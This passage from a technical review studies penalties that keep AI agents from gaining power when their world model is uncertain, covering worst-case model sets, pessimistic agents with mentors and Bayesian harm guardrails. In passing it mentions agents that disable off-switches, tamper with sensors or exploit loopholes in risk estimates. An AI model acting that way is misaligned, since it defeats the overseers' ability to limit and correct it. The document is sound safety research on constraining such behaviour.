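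The tail average can also be understood as the highest mean possible if the posterior may understate any model's probability by a factor of up to 1/α. For the worst tenth, α is 0.1, so each model's probability may be up to ten times its stated value, as long as the total is still 1. The third model's probability then rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the second model gets the remaining 0.5, and the mean is 11. This suggests that a designer who thinks the posterior could understate a dangerous model's probability tenfold should set α to 0.1.

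However, a model with a prior probability of zero stays at zero no matter what that probability is multiplied by. Known guarantees for sets built from a posterior also depend on realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the candidates with non-zero prior probability.

### Worst-case sets of models

A designer who does not trust the probabilities can use them only to decide which models to consider, then take the highest gain in any of those models as the estimate. The tuning parameter is the rule for admitting models to the set. If the designer admits the most probable models until they cover 95% of the probability, the set contains the first two models and the estimate is 2. If the models must cover 99%, the set also includes the third and the estimate is 20.

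The set can also contain infinitely many models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a common way to build such a set. The designer starts from the observed frequencies of each transition and includes all transition probabilities within some distance of them, using a smaller distance where there are more observations. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true world, the highest power under any model in the set has at least a 95% chance of equaling or exceeding the agent's true power.

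For a given goal, the quantity to compute is

max over models P in the set, max over policies π, of V(π, P)

where V(π, P) is the value the agent obtains for that goal by following policy π in model P. Robust planning, the field that developed these sets, usually looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed value, which means maximising over policies the minimum over models. With power, the worst case is the model in which the agent could do most, so both operations are maximisations.

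This makes one part of the problem easier. In robust planning, the best policy may need to remember the past. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible models, where the agent's first move reveals which is true and the agent does better by adjusting to it. The power calculation selects a single model, for which a policy that depends only on the current state can achieve the maximum.

The search is tractable if the set is rectangular, which means that the transition probabilities possible in one state do not depend on those chosen for another. The name comes from the rectangle, where any point along the width can go with any point along the height. In the most common version, the choice is also independent for each action. The designer can then find the maximum by repeatedly updating every state's value:

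V(s) ← max over actions a, max over p in P(s, a), of R(s) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′)

P(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities still possible for action a in state s. Grand-Clément shows that, for a fixed policy, choosing the transition probabilities in each state is mathematically the same as choosing an action there, so finding the worst model is an ordinary decision problem. When the aim is to maximise power, the agent's action and the model are chosen for the same goal, so the designer can treat the pair as one combined action. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that each round of updates in robust planning multiplies the error by at most γ. The same holds here, so with γ at 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the initial error remains after 50 rounds.

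Each update can also be simple. Suppose an action has led to a corridor in 80% of tries and to an office in 20%, but never to the control room, and that the agent's power in these places is 1, 2 and 20 respectively. The observed average power is 1.2. If the set allows a total absolute difference of 0.3 from the observed frequencies, the worst case moves a probability of 0.15 from the corridor to the control room, which raises the average to 0.65 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.05.

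How the designer measures distance affects how hard an exact answer is to compute. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find the worst model when the agent's policy is fixed. If the set limits the total difference or the largest single difference, the number of arithmetic operations grows only polynomially with the size of the problem for a fixed γ. If the set limits the ordinary Euclidean distance, finding an exact answer is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, a problem whose difficulty has been an open question since 1976. Approximate answers are much easier to compute, and a penalty rarely needs an exact one.

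*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used rectangular sets to find policies whose worst-case cost stayed below a limit. On four small test problems, its method took 49 to 177 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 191 to 620 seconds for an earlier method.

### Why general sets are hard

When choices in different states depend on each other, the designer cannot maximise state by state. Grand-Clément proves how hard the maximisation can then be, using a problem that amounts to the following. A traveller starts at home and moves at random between towns along one-way roads. The set contains every assignment of probabilities to the roads in which the probabilities on the roads into each town add up to 1, and so do those on the roads out. This links the towns, because raising the probability of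 one road into a town leaves less for the others. If the goal gives a reward of 1 for each step away from home, its value reaches a certain known maximum only if some round trip visits every town exactly once.

Finding out whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves all large cases efficiently. The traveller has no decisions to make, so the whole difficulty comes from the search over models. (Grand-Clément's version pays for being at home and looks for the lowest value, which is equivalent.)

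A designer can avoid the problem by enlarging the set until it is rectangular. Enlarging the set can't lower the highest power in it, so the estimate is still a valid upper bound, but it may include power that the agent has in none of the original models. In the earlier vault example, the agent can open only one of the two doors in its way. A rectangular set treats the doors separately, so it includes a model in which both open, and the designer penalizes the agent for full access to the vault.

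This looseness is common. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that the sets that make the best use of the data are often not rectangular. Grand-Clément (2024) found in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that whenever state-by-state updates solve a robust planning problem with a non-rectangular set, some rectangular set gives the same answers. The designer therefore has to accept either a looser bound from a rectangular set or a harder computation with a non-rectangular one.

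### The same calculation drives exploration

Reinforcement learning algorithms already maximise over both policies and models, but for the opposite purpose, which is to encourage exploration. An exploring agent can assume that the world is as favourable as the evidence allows and act accordingly. It does well if the assumption is right and learns something if it is wrong. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) cites UCRL, an algorithm from 2006, as a well-known example.

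A worst-case power penalty is therefore nearly as large as possible for an untried action. Without any observations, the set contains every possible result of the action, including certain arrival in the state where the agent has the most power. The attainable utility after the action is then the current reward plus γ times the highest value of any state. This high estimate would lead an explorer to try the action, whereas the penalty discourages it. A designer can thus adapt existing exploration code by changing a sign, but getting that sign wrong would produce an agent that seeks out unknown sources of power.

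One published method does reward uncertain power on purpose. In 2025, Obst, Weigend and Graf, in *Empowerment Under Uncertainty*, proposed BAERLE, which gives an exploring agent the bonus

α × (mean of empowerment) + β × (variance of empowerment)

whenever the mean exceeds a small threshold, and no bonus otherwise. The weights α and β set how much the agent values control and uncertainty. If both are 1, and the mean and variance come from the three-model example, the bonus is 2.2 + 16.9 = 19.1. Together with the task reward of 5, the action is then worth 24.1 to the agent. With the same amount as a charge, it would be worth −14.1.

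BAERLE would need changes before a designer could use it in a penalty. Its threshold keeps the agent away from events it cannot control, but in a penalty it would exempt a rare, large gain whenever the mean was low. With a 1% chance of gaining 20, for example, the mean is only 0.2. BAERLE's variance is also a questionable sign of epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from the diversity of 100 candidate actions tracked in a single learned model. Even in a perfectly known world, many different actions could be equally useful for gaining control. Obst and colleagues report only early experiments and say that a full evaluation is still under way.

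*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) similarly combines empowerment with information gain, the expected improvement of the world model, and tests both their sum and their product as a reward. Only the sum would make sense as a penalty. With the product, the penalty would be zero for an action known to give the agent enormous power, because the agent would have nothing left to learn about it.

### Subtracting the baseline

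Even correct upper bounds can produce too small a charge when the designer subtracts one from another. Suppose two models are possible:

| | Power after acting | Power after doing nothing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| Model B | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Upper bound | 8 | 7 | +1 |

Both upper bounds are correct, but subtracting one from the other does not give an upper bound on the agent's gain. The difference is 1, yet the agent gains 6 if model A is true. The bounds come from different models, so the subtraction compares acting under one model with doing nothing under another.

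Attainable utility preservation makes the error larger because it divides the change by the baseline. With one auxiliary goal, the penalty before weighting is 6/2 = 3 in model A and 4/7, or about 0.57, in model B. The penalty calculated from the upper bounds is 1/7, or about 0.14.

The most accurate remedy is to subtract within each model and then take the largest result. This is easy with ensembles and posteriors, because the designer already has a list of models. It is harder with an infinite set. Both numbers must come from the same model, so the designer can't separately choose the most favourable transition probabilities for acting and for doing nothing, even if the set is rectangular. Ganguly and colleagues found a related problem when combining reward and cost. The worst model for the reward may not be the worst for the cost, so the usual state-by-state method fails.

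A simpler remedy is to subtract a lower bound for doing nothing from the upper bound for acting. Here that gives 8 − 2 = 6, which happens to be exact, but the result can be too high. If model B gave 9 for acting and 7 for doing nothing, the bounds would give 9 − 2 = 7, although the largest gain in either model would still be 6. If the penalty also applies to losses, the designer must also subtract a lower bound for acting from the upper bound for doing nothing, and penalize the agent by the larger of the two results.

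### A charge at each step instead of a search over models

For continuous worlds, even a simple set of models can make the search impractical. Wendl and colleagues faced this problem with SOOPER, an algorithm that lets a robot learn a task while keeping its expected cost, for instance from hitting obstacles, below a limit. When the learned behaviour looks too risky, SOOPER switches to a cautious fallback policy, so it needs an upper bound on that policy's future cost. Its set contains every model f that satisfies

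| f(s, a) − μ(s, a) | ≤ β σ(s, a)

for all states and actions. Here μ is the best-guess prediction of the next state, σ is the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction, and β sets the width of the set. Instead of searching for the worst f, SOOPER evaluates the fallback policy in the best-guess model and adds a charge for uncertainty at each step:

upper bound = expected total of γᵗ × ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + κ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ )

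In this formula c is the ordinary cost, ‖σ‖ is the overall size of the uncertainty, and κ is a multiplier. (Wendl and colleagues write it as a λ, a letter taken here by the penalty weight.)

The proof relies on an earlier lemma, but its logic is simple. Imagine replacing the best guess with the worst model for a single step. The predicted next state then shifts by an amount that βσ limits. Random noise in the world spreads out both predictions, so after a small shift they still largely overlap, and the part that does not overlap is at most proportional to the shift divided by the noise level. Only in that part can the future cost differ, and it can't rise by more than the largest possible total, which is the maximum cost per step divided by 1 − γ. Multiplying these two limits bounds the damage from one step, and adding up the discounted damage over all steps bounds the effect of the worst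 model. The resulting multiplier is

κ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √d) × β / ν

where d is the number of dimensions of the state, ν is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is the maximum cost per step or a constant of the learned model, whichever is larger.

SOOPER applies the bound to one fixed policy, while power requires the best policy. The step-by-step argument works for any policy, so a designer can maximise over policies on both sides. In any model in the set, the attainable utility for a goal is then at most the best value the agent could achieve in the best-guess model with a bonus of κ‖σ‖ added to each step's reward. Wendl and colleagues use a bonus of this form to make SOOPER explore, and they prove that it gives an upper bound on the best achievable task performance. Subtracting κ‖σ‖ instead gives a lower bound, which the designer needs for the inaction baseline. The designer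 therefore solves two ordinary learning problems for each auxiliary goal, with no search over models. The method does not extend directly to empowerment, which is not a sum of rewards over time.

The multiplier that the proof requires can be very large. With γ at 0.99, a C of 1, four dimensions, a β of 2 and a noise level of 0.1, κ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds a penalty of 5.94 at every step, although the true cost of a step can't exceed 1. In this example, the bound improves on assuming the maximum cost at every step only if the uncertainty is typically below about 0.00017. A designer can choose a smaller multiplier, but then the proof no longer applies. The version that Wendl and colleagues tested stayed within its cost limits, but it also departs from the theory by using the spread of an ensemble in place of σ. Its penalties are therefore only as reliable as that estimate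 of uncertainty.

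## What has been proved about acting on the worst plausible model

A worst-case estimate is reliable only if the set of models behind it includes the true world. The agent also has to do some useful work while it assumes the worst. The closest proofs on these points concern reward and harm, so a designer has to check which parts also hold for power.

### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

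In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter give their agent a list of candidate world models, possibly infinite, each with a non-zero prior probability. At every step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their total posterior probability exceeds β, then follows the policy whose lowest value across those models is highest.

Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and a plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in them, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. If β is 0.90, the agent keeps the first two models and scores the plan at 0.8. If β is 0.96, it keeps all three and scores the plan at 0, so it would prefer a plan worth 0.1 in every model.

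The agent can also let a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designer already trusts. To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world model and one mentor model from its posterior and calculates how much that mentor would achieve in that world. The agent defers if the result exceeds its own best worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its best worst-case value is zero.

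Cohen and Hutter proved that the value of the agent's own policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that a computer could recognise from the agent's history within chosen limits on time and memory. With high probability, the agent never causes such an event for the first time, so if the event ever happens, the mentor's action brought it about first. The designer does not have to describe the event to the agent, or even think of it. The probability is at least

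1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world model and c is a constant that depends on the event.

The proof uses a model, here called the doom model, that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c is the doom model's prior probability divided by the true model's. Until the event happens, both models predict the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the doom model, in which any plan that causes the event at the next step is worth zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or, if every plan is worth zero, defers to the mentor.

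The doom model's probability rises and falls with the true model's, so the doom model could still drop out if an unlucky run of observations made the true model look very improbable. The proof bounds this risk using the reciprocal of the true model's posterior probability. This reciprocal does not rise on average, so it behaves like the price of a share from which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value, an investor could expect a gain by buying at the start and selling at that point. The true model's probability therefore has at most a 1/k chance of ever falling to 1/k of its prior.

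β may have to be very close to 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control can raise w, because the posterior at the end of that period becomes the new prior. But the period can't raise c. If w is nearly 1 and the doom model is a thousand times less probable than the true one, a 99% guarantee requires a β of about 0.99999. At a β of 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

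### What the mentor adds and what the theory costs

An agent that expects the worst from anything new has no reason to try it, so it never collects the data that would correct an overly pessimistic prediction. The delivery robot could avoid an untested key for ever, even if the key opens only a cupboard. If a mentor uses the key once on the robot's behalf, the robot sees what happens and can drop the models that predicted something worse.

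An agent with this kind of pessimism can outperform its mentor rather than just copy it. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for choosing heads and 1/2 for choosing tails, while the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose, and so averages 0.75. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. For complex environments, they argue only informally that the agent would outperform a human mentor. Their reason is that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

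Relying on a mentor to limit an agent's power also has a weakness, because the theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor is a caretaker who properly picks up the master key, the event has a precedent, and the theorem no longer applies if the robot picks it up too. The designer would therefore need a mentor who works with no more power than the agent should have.

Because these results are so general, nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it, but the algorithm examines every possible future up to a horizon. With γ at 0.99 and a tolerated error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, so an agent with only two actions, two observations and two rewards has more than 10⁴¹⁴ futures to evaluate at each decision.

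The performance results also describe what happens eventually, without specifying when. Cohen and Hutter note that nobody can bound an agent's total losses in environments this general, because some contain traps from which it can never recover.

### Putting power in place of reward

The agent in these theorems avoids unprecedented events because they might reduce its reward. It does not estimate its own power, and it can still gain power in ways that have a precedent. But the theorem can cover an event defined by the agent's power. In the true world, each history leaves the agent with a definite amount of power, so "the agent's power passes 10 for the first time" is an event. The theorem applies if a computer can calculate that power within the chosen limits. This condition is restrictive because the calculation involves a search over policies.

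The proof can also be adapted to a penalty based on the highest power gain across the kept models. The adapted proof replaces the doom model with one that matches the true world until the event and afterwards lets the agent produce any observation it chooses. The agent keeps this model for the same reason and with the same probability as before. Any action that would cause the event then receives a penalty close to the maximum, and a large enough penalty weight deters the agent.

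This version depends on the inaction baseline. If the agent could just as well cause the event one step later, it already has most of that power after waiting, so comparing acting with waiting one step misses the gain, as happened with the off-switch in the 2019 tests. The argument therefore works only if the opportunity is lost when the agent waits, or if the baseline assumes the agent never takes it.

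The protection also fails to distinguish dangerous events from harmless ones. "The robot opens the stationery drawer for the first time" is an event too, and if the list of models is long enough, one of them predicts that opening the drawer will give the robot control of everything. A β high enough to keep a model that predicts danger from an untested master key may also keep equally probable models that predict danger from thousands of drawers.

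### A cautious theory as an upper bound

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. If one of the candidate theories is correct, the highest harm prediction among them is at least as high as the correct one, even if most of the theories predict less harm. Since some theories are more credible than others, the guardrail selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction as an upper bound.

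The same rule applies to the earlier example, with power in place of harm. The three models had probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and power gains of 1, 2 and 20. The products of probability and power gain are 0.70, 0.50 and 1.00, so the rule selects the third model and sets the penalty at 20. If the third model's probability were 0.03 and the first's 0.72, the products would be 0.72, 0.50 and 0.60. The rule would then select the first model and set the penalty at 1, below the ordinary mean of 1.82.

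For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues proved that the bound eventually holds. They assumed a countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one, with a non-zero prior probability. With probability 1, there is some number of observations N after which the true theory is always the most probable. From that point, the selected theory never predicts less harm than the true theory.

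Their Lemma 3.2 makes the step from harm to power easy, because it covers any bounded, non-negative function f of the theory and the data. Write τ\* for the true theory, τ̃ for the selected one and P for the posterior probability. After N observations,

P(τ\*) f(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃) f(τ̃) ≥ P(τ\*) f(τ\*)

The left inequality holds because the true theory is now the most probable, and the right one holds because τ̃ has the highest product. Dividing both ends by P(τ\*) gives f(τ̃) ≥ f(τ\*).

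Empowerment can serve as f because it lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of action sequences. A change in power can be negative, so the designer would have to count losses as zero or use absolute differences, as attainable utility preservation does. SCALE also needs a minimum value, since dividing by it could otherwise make the penalty grow without limit.

For a power penalty, however, the lemma achieves less than it appears to. Nobody can tell from the data when N has passed. Once it has, the most probable theory is the true one, so a plug-in estimate from that theory is exactly right and needs no margin at all. Pessimism matters before that point, when the rule ensures only that

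f(τ̃) ≥ f(τ\*) × P(τ\*) / P(τ̃)

If the third model is true in the altered example, this amounts to a charge of at least 0.83 for a gain of 20.

Untried actions are a worse problem, because the lemma defines a theory as a probability distribution over the recorded data. Two theories that differ only in what an untried key would open imply the same distribution, so they count as one theory, even if the agent would gain 1 unit of power under one and 20 under the other. A pessimistic penalty is meant mainly for cases like this.

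### When the agent chooses its own data

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are rarely independent. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues replace the single cautious theory with a set. They rank the theories by posterior probability, then divide each theory's probability by the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The set contains every theory for which this ratio is at least α. For three theories with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the ratios are 1, 0.26 and 0.05, so the set contains the first two if α is 0.1 and all three if α is 0.04.

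If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at every step. The proof uses the same argument about fair bets. If the true theory stays in the set, the highest harm probability predicted by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true harm probability, from the first observation onwards.

Bengio and colleagues state this result only for harm, but the proof requires only that the true theory is in the set, so the highest power under any theory in the set is also an upper bound on the agent's true power. The theories no longer have to make different predictions about the data, so the bound covers untried keys. A designer of a power penalty would therefore do better to start from this result than from Lemma 3.2. Choosing α is difficult because knowing the prior probability of the true theory requires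 knowing which theory is true.

The set can also protect against faulty records. Suppose one theory describes the harm that occurs and another describes the harm that the sensors record. While the sensors work properly, the data can't distinguish the two theories, and with a small enough α both probably stay in the set. If the true theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. The same reasoning would apply to power that the agent's sensors miss, such as control over the undetected box in Klyubin and colleagues' example.

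Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and its average reward is the number of its features that also appear on a hidden list. The 1,024 possible lists are the candidate theories, and all start equally probable. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so an agent that seeks high rewards also runs the greatest risk. Episodes last at most 25 steps.

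Over 10,000 episodes, the set-based guardrail rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards low. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages harm over the posterior, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The single-theory rule was about as restrictive as the set-based guardrail with a low α, even though the data were not independent.

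With a prior of 1/1,024 for the true theory, the formula guarantees that the estimate is high enough about 90% of the time when α is 0.0001, and guarantees nothing once α reaches 0.001. The estimates were high enough more often than the formula requires. But with a large α, the estimates that were high enough were mostly for the safer actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger.

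The permitted risk per action also matters. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed actions with a harm probability of up to 0.1. With 25 actions in a row at that limit, the machine explodes 93% of the time. Small permitted gains in power could add up in the same way.

The experiment gives little evidence that moderate pessimism beats averaging. But it was an easy test for averaging, because the harm probability in an averaged model is exactly the average of the separate models' harm probabilities. Empowerment in an averaged model can be far too low, as with the two-button panel, so a similar experiment on power could turn out differently.

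### A form of power that no model contains

All these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the candidate models. Suppose the delivery robot could plug itself into a network socket and unlock every door remotely, but in all its candidate models, sockets are just part of the wall. Each model predicts zero power gain from using the socket. The largest prediction is therefore zero, and the robot incurs no penalty whether β is 0.5 or 0.999999. Raising β only adds models from the existing list, and lowering α has the same limitation.

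Cohen and Hutter meet the assumption by using a very large list of world models. Their main example includes every model whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. They consider this list large enough to make the assumption harmless, but it is far too large to use in practice.

There are good reasons to doubt that a manageable list of models would contain the true world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of models that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the physical world is computationally far more complex than the agent. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that realizability also fails when the environment contains agents at least as capable as the learner. A power penalty is especially exposed to this failure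 because an agent's power often depends on how people and other systems respond to it.

Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior can instead concentrate on the theories closest to the true one in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Such theories can still badly underestimate power. For example, a model that ignores the socket may predict almost every observation perfectly but miss nearly all the power that the robot could gain.

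The posterior may also never settle. In another of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a coin is fair, but the only theories with non-zero probability say it is biased towards heads or, equally strongly, towards tails. The evidence for one over the other follows a random walk, so the posterior swings for ever between near-certainty in each. Suppose each theory gives its favoured side a 90% chance, and the agent's power gain is 1 if the coin favours heads and 20 if it favours tails. After two more heads than tails, the odds are 81 to 1 for heads. The single-theory rule then gives a power gain of 1, and so does a worst case over the models that cover 95% of the posterior. If the next toss is tails, the odds fall to 9 to 1 and both give 20.

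Even if the list contains the true world, a practical system would have only an approximate posterior. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate it, but they expect the cautious set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. They leave open how to correct for the networks' errors, and how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. They also do not bound how overcautious the agent could be, since simple theories that fit all the data may still imply that harmless actions are dangerous. They suggest, as one remedy, having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour.

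### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Recent work on imprecise beliefs weakens realizability by allowing each hypothesis to describe only part of the world. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to each action, and the true distribution may be a different member of the set each time. For example, a hypothesis about a household robot could give exact probabilities for how objects move and a wide range of probabilities for what people do. The true world must still always stay within the limits of at least one hypothesis on the list, but that hypothesis doesn't have to be a complete model of it.

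For power, this would allow a hypothesis that leaves open what happens when the robot touches a socket. The designer could calculate the highest power consistent with that hypothesis and penalize the robot for it, without having foreseen how the socket works. But someone still has to include a hypothesis that is vague about the right things, such as the effect of touching a socket. If it is vague about everything, the robot receives the maximum penalty for every action.

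The guarantees in this work are about reward. Appel and Kosoy measure how far the learner falls short of the best result that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee against a hostile environment. In two special cases, the total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They do not address, in general, how much computation the learner needs. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome, and showed that several slight generalisations are NP-hard.

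A small average shortfall is poor protection against gains in power. These learners have to explore to find out which hypothesis is true, and the theory treats each round as a fresh start. An agent that gains lasting control of a building in round 3 has not been contained, even if it performs well over the next 10,000 rounds.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this general kind, which assigns probabilities to some possibilities and takes the worst case over others. In one test, it chose repeatedly between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm could also cause a loss of 1,000. The agent took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky, while ordinary Bayesian agents assigned a probability to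 each. The Bayesian results below are for agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst case | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

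Regret is the expected reward lost compared with a policy that knows the true world. In a safe world, each choice of the worse arm loses 0.4, so the worst-case agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices, compared with one for the Bayesian agent. The worst-case rule gave strong protection against a badly wrong prior but lost much more reward when danger was rare. Every agent considered a trap possible from the start, so Aryal and colleagues tested giving a danger too little weight, which is a milder failure than leaving it out altogether.

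They also show that worst-case caution can be permanent. In another test, the agent chooses between two arms. It knows only that the first gives a reward with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both probabilities may change at every step. It always chooses the second arm, however often the first gives a reward, because past results don't narrow the range for the next step. A penalty for power based on a range that data can't narrow would likewise never fall.

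In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied hypotheses that sometimes stop making predictions, so their probabilities add up to less than 1. Researchers often treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and receives no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as total ignorance instead, so that each hypothesis represents every way of assigning the missing probability.

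Suppose a hypothesis assigns a 60% chance that an action leads to a corridor, where the agent's power is 0, and a 10% chance that it leads to a control room, where its power is 20. The remaining 30% is unassigned. If the unassigned 30% is treated as death, the agent's expected power is 2. If the designer scales the stated probabilities up to 100%, it is about 2.9. If all of the unassigned 30% might belong to the control room, it is 8. An agent that treats unassigned probability as death is pessimistic about its reward, but a power penalty calculated the same way would be too small.

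Wyeth and Hutter also proved that, under certain conditions, a program can approach the worst-case value from below. If the policy is fixed and the goal is bounded and computable, applying this result to the goal's shortfall from its maximum shows that a program can approach the highest plausible value from above. The designer could stop the calculation at any time and have a valid upper bound, but couldn't tell how loose it is.

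They add that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. A pessimistic estimate of power has to be justified by the fact that underestimating power and overestimating it are not equally bad.

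## How charging for uncertain power changes an agent's behaviour

An agent under a power penalty acts only when the reward it expects exceeds the penalty, and doing nothing incurs no penalty. A higher estimate of power therefore stops some actions, as the designer intends. But the agent can also lower the penalty by reducing its own uncertainty, and it collects no data about the actions it avoids.

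### A margin works differently from a larger penalty weight

Suppose a delivery robot can do a job worth 5 with either of two keys. It has used one of them many times and knows that this key raises its power by 2. The other key is unlabelled. It has an 80% chance of opening nothing important and a 20% chance of raising the robot's power by 10, so the gain has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. The table gives the robot's reward after the charge.

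| Rule for the charge | Known key | Unlabelled key |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain, λ = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean gain, λ = 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations, λ = 1 | 3 | −5 |

Tripling the penalty weight stops the robot from using either key, whereas the margin increases the penalty only for the unlabelled key. A designer who wants a careful but useful robot would prefer the margin, if the robot can do its job with familiar actions.

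The margin depends on how uncertain the robot is, which is a poor guide to danger. A third key that is certain to raise the robot's power by 6 would incur a penalty of 6. The unlabelled key's penalty is 10, even though its mean gain is only a third as large. A pessimistic penalty can therefore push an agent towards sources of power that it understands well. This is the right choice if a gain of 10 would be a disaster and a gain of 6 would not, but the wrong one if harm rises steadily with power.

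### When doing nothing becomes the best choice

A large enough λ stops every action that carries a charge, and a large enough margin stops every action whose effect on power is uncertain. Designers hope for an intermediate setting that lets the agent work but avoid serious harm. Lindner and colleagues argue that in some environments no such setting exists.

The argument concerns chaotic environments, where small disturbances grow until the whole state of the world is different. For example, suppose a cleaning robot can take a long route for a reward of 1 or a shortcut that breaks a vase for 1.2. Any movement disturbs the air and eventually changes the weather, which the impact measure counts as a deviation of 100. Breaking the vase adds 5. The robot takes the shortcut if the penalty weight λ is below about 0.011 and does nothing if λ is higher. The long route beats the shortcut only when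 λ is above 0.04, but its penalty is then more than 4, which outweighs its reward of 1. If the measure didn't count changes to the weather, the robot would take the long route for any λ above 0.04.

Designers may miss a useful λ even when one exists. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job. If the weather counted for 20 instead of 100, the robot would take the long route only when λ was between 0.04 and 0.05. A designer who lowered λ from 0.12 in steps of 0.03 would see the robot stand still at 0.06 and break the vase at 0.03. Lindner and colleagues warn of this kind of jump.

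A measure of power should be less affected by chaos than a measure of change in the world. Attainable utility is an average over what could happen, so changes the agent cannot control largely cancel out. The robot's movements may alter which days are rainy, but its chance of keeping a garden dry stays about the same. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories, an idea they take from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. They knew of no working implementation in 2021.

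However, they also point out that the incentive to do nothing grows as agents become better at predicting the consequences of their actions. An agent that could foresee which movement brings rain would have some power over the weather. A pessimistic estimate makes this problem arise sooner, because the designer may be unable to rule out that the agent has such foresight. The designer can learn the effects of ordinary walking from thousands of uneventful steps, but not what a cleverly chosen sequence of steps could achieve. If every action therefore carries a similar margin, the margin has the same effect as the 100 for the weather.

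The best reply draws on Lindner and colleagues' distinction between typical actions, such as moving, which serve many tasks, and atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. Stopping atypical actions interferes much less with normal work. An agent usually has more data about typical actions, so a margin that shrinks with data will fall mostly on atypical ones. Raising λ can't target atypical actions in this way. The reply works only if the margin shrinks, which requires the designer to accept ordinary experience as evidence of the limits on what the agent could do with familiar actions.

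### What small simulated worlds showed

The main experiments on penalties of this kind, from 2019 and 2020, did not add a margin for uncertainty, but they show how soon a penalty leads to inaction and what other effects it can have.

Turner and colleagues first tested attainable utility preservation in five small grids, each with one possible side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it
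- bumping into a person
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet that was already moving towards a person

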